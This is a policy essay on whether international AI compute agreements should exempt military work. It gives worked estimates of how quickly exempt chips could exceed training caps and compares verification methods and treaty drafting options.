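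The National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to the New York Times, the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). It is unclear whether all the companies complied (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*), and their joint statement does not mention a pause. The NSA has since disputed that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), so the evidence for the request still rests on press reports.

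The companies describe their work as a safety test, in which they check how well a model can break codes before releasing it so that defenders have time to act. A codebreaking agency could want the same results for its own purposes, and the same model, chips and staff could produce them. If the companies had formed the small team the NSA reportedly wanted, a government could have argued that a national security exemption covered the team's work from that day, along with any model the team trained.

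The episode also suggests that security agencies don't always want AI to advance faster. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". Intelligence officials worried, among other things, that China might steal the cryptography work. But if the report is right, the restraint was secret, so China could not confirm that the United States was holding models back and had no reason to do the same.

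### How much an exempt share could train

The following example uses invented numbers. A state owns one million advanced chips and assigns 5 percent of them to exempt military work. An agreement bans non-exempt training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's frontier AI law. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is below its top speed because chips in a large training run spend some time waiting for data.

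The 50,000 exempt chips perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day and pass the cap in about 58 days. If *C* is the cap, *N* the total number of chips, *s* the exempt share and *r* the useful operations per chip per second, the time in days is *C* / (86,400 × *N* × *s* × *r*). The table shows how this time changes with the exempt share and the cap.

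| Exempt share | Chips | Cap of 10^24 | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^26 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 1% | 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 5% | 50,000 | 14 hours | 5.8 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| 20% | 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 1.4 days | 14 days | 145 days |

The two lowest figures are thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty and the AI Act. At either level, a 1 percent exemption would let an army pass the cap within a month. The exempt share would have to stay below about 0.8 percent, or 7,900 chips, to keep exempt chips from reaching 10^26 operations within a year.

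The 58-day estimate may be too short, because it assumes the army would use all its chips for training. The army would probably want many of them for running models, and if it trained on only half, the 58 days would become 116. Other assumptions make the exemption look safer than it is. If efficiency triples each year, as MIRI's draft assumes, then after one year the same 50,000 chips could match the banned model in about 19 days. The estimate also assumes a fixed share of exempt chips, but a government that temporarily moved all its chips under the exemption would pass the cap in less than three days.

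*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that searching for undeclared data centres could work for sites with more than roughly 50,000 chips, but would be less reliable than tracking the chips themselves. An army could also spread its chips over many smaller sites to avoid detection. To be cautious, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will be able to train one model across many data centres with little loss of efficiency.

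### What inspectors could learn without learning secrets

The verification studies of 2025 are mostly about how a state could prove that it was following rules on AI without handing over its models, data or code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to confirm both that the declared uses of chips follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses. A state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weaker, so the whole system is only as reliable as that check.

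An exemption leaves a permanent gap in the second task. Inspectors could account for 95 percent of a state's chips and still miss the training run that mattered. The paper's methods are designed for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They would cover the 58-day run, but not the small, specialised models that armies also want.

Harack and colleagues assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover it. In July 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They expected verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain "limited" even then, because weapons move around and few armies would let a rival examine their software in detail. Exempting weapons from an agreement would therefore remove few rules that anyone could have checked,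 but exempting military data centres would remove rules that inspectors may soon be able to verify.

The methods that are ready now are fairly simple. Inspectors could count chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure none left the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates most of this as feasible within a year or two, if governments grant physical access. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, and national intelligence-gathering and staff interviews have precedents in other fields. How well people-based methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. They would probably work worse in a military programme, which chooses its staff partly for their ability to keep secrets.

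Counting chips does not reveal what the chips are doing. Under one proposal, the operator would keep a record of every large job, and inspectors would have parts of those jobs re-run in a data centre both sides trust. If the results match, the record is probably accurate. But the operator would have to supply the code, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

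Cryptography may reduce that risk. In the scheme Harack and colleagues describe, the inspected state first hands over a short code calculated from its data, called a commitment. Nobody can work out the data from the code, but the code would no longer match if the state later altered the data. The state then takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and secured, where an agreed program tests it and releases only the result. The commitments could come from "confidential computing", a security feature already in some leading AI chips, or from new devices attached to the network.

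Neither version is ready for use between rivals. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but Baker and colleagues expect capable attackers could break current implementations. Harack and colleagues think developers might design and install separate network devices in as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take years to reach enough data centres. Each side would also need to be confident that the other had not hidden a back door in the equipment.

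A cruder method, which needs no code, is to limit how fast data can move in and out of each group of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, whereas using a model sends little more than text in and out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that when Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, runs on groups of 128 chips, each group must send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second for ordinary training but only about 85 kilobytes a second when people use the model. Techniques for training over slow connections might reduce the training figure to 13 megabytes a second. Inspectors could therefore limit each group's outside connection to about 125 kilobytes a second, which would leave room for text but make large training runs roughly a hundred times slower, even with those techniques. The 58-day run in the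 example above would take almost 16 years.

Inspectors could enforce the limit by checking cables and switches and watching them on camera. But loading the model over such a slow connection would take about 75 days, so operators would need brief periods of faster access, perhaps every 48 hours. Images and video need more capacity than text, so an army that wanted a model to study drone footage would object. A government could also reconnect the chips at full speed whenever it decided to leave the agreement. The figures are rough and based on one model from 2024, so negotiators would need new ones.

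### Drafting options between full exclusion and none

Negotiators have options between exempting military AI completely and treating it like all other AI. The table compares five intermediate designs with these two extremes.

| Design | What it protects | What it leaks | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exclusion | All military work | Any model an army can train | Nobody outside the state |
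| "Exclusively military" test | Dedicated military projects | Projects that a state labels military from the start | Mainly the state itself |
| Training covered, use exempt | Targets, prompts and operations | Harmful use of permitted models; training disguised as use | Inspectors who monitor chips and connections |
| Declared sites under managed access | The content of work at each site | Undeclared sites | International or rival inspectors |
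| Exclusions that states notify and that expire | Purpose and content, for a time | Models trained during that time | Other parties, for the notices and the chips |
| Equivalent national rules | All secrets, from foreigners | Weak, unenforced or repealed rules | Domestic auditors, legislators and courts |
| No exclusion | Only what general confidentiality rules cover | Hidden projects; states that refuse to join | Inspectors, at every site |

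An "exclusively military" test would take the word "exclusively" from the AI Act. Claude would stay under the agreement because it has civilian customers, however the Pentagon used its copy. But a new model built only for an army would be exempt from the start, and 50,000 chips could finish training it in two months. The test also depends on intent. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that are solely about intent from their study because other states cannot verify them. As a more observable substitute, Baker and colleagues suggest restricting a model's training data, such as data on weapons. They add that small models are often good enough for narrow military tasks, and those models would escape checks designed for large ones.

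An agreement that covers training but exempts use fits the available tools better. An army would have to obey the same training cap as a company but could run permitted models in secret, and the connection limits described above would let inspectors check compliance without reading any prompts. This design would not have restricted the use of Claude or Grok in the Iran war, so it is a poor choice for governments worried about AI in targeting. It is a reasonable choice if their concern is ever more capable models.

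Its weak point is the definition of training. Developers now improve models after the main training run, partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good answers. Much of that work is running the model, so from outside it can look like ordinary use. An agreement would have to count this later training too, and the connection limits would be less effective against it.

Managed access at declared sites would bring military data centres into the agreement while letting the military shield their contents, much as chemical weapons inspections do. Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets, which would also leave most military computers uninspected. Inspectors might need to see code only once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests measuring the chips' power use while an inspector confirms that they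 are doing permitted work, then monitoring only their power use. A large change in the pattern of power use would justify another visit.

Armies may not want to reveal where their data centres are. Harack and colleagues call for research on data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify before the army moved them to an undisclosed location. The secrecy would protect the sites from attack, but the monitoring equipment would have to travel with the containers and keep working where no inspector could visit. Managed access would still miss a site that the state never declared, so it would have to be combined with the tracking of chips from the factory onward.

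Under the next design, a state could exempt a project only by notifying the other parties, and the exemption would end on a fixed date unless the state renewed it. The nuclear safeguards system has a similar arrangement for submarine fuel. An expiry date does not help much if the state can finish what it wants to do before then. In the example, a 30-day exemption for 50,000 chips would allow about 5.2 × 10^25 operations, roughly half the cap. The army could save its half-trained model and finish training it under the next exemption.

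The agreement would do better to limit the total computing that a state may exempt. With the chips in the example, 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days (one chip-day is one chip working for one day). Exempting 10,000 chips for 100 days would use only about a third of that. Inspectors could count the chips when they left monitoring and when they returned, but any model trained on them in between would remain outside monitoring. By contrast, inspectors can at least measure submarine fuel when it returns to safeguards.

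A sealed record could reduce this problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a kind of escrow in which a state commits to its full account at the start, in encrypted form, and reveals parts of it later. An army might agree to open its training records after five years, when the operational secrets in them were out of date. That would be too late to stop a dangerous model, but the prospect of disclosure might deter some cheating.

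A duty to apply equivalent national rules would be the least demanding option for armies. Each government would hold its own security agencies to the standards it had promised to impose on companies, without foreign inspectors. This might work tolerably well for testing, record-keeping and protection against theft, because governments have their own reasons to want reliable models. It would be a weak way to enforce a cap, because a rival would have to trust auditors it cannot question. A government could also rescind its rules, as President Trump did with the American framework in June 2026. The agreement could require states to publish their rules and announce any changes, which would reveal a repeal but not whether an agency was secretly breaking the rules.

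These designs can work together. An agreement could count all large groups of chips, including military ones, and cap training for everyone, while exempting weapons and intelligence operations and relying on national rules for how agencies use the models they have. The cap could still work because the exempt activities would not include large training runs. It could not work if the chips themselves were exempt, unless the exempt share was tiny or the cap was very high. Armies would have to let outsiders count their chips and inspect the cables, which is far less access than reading their code but more than any government with frontier AI has yet offered.
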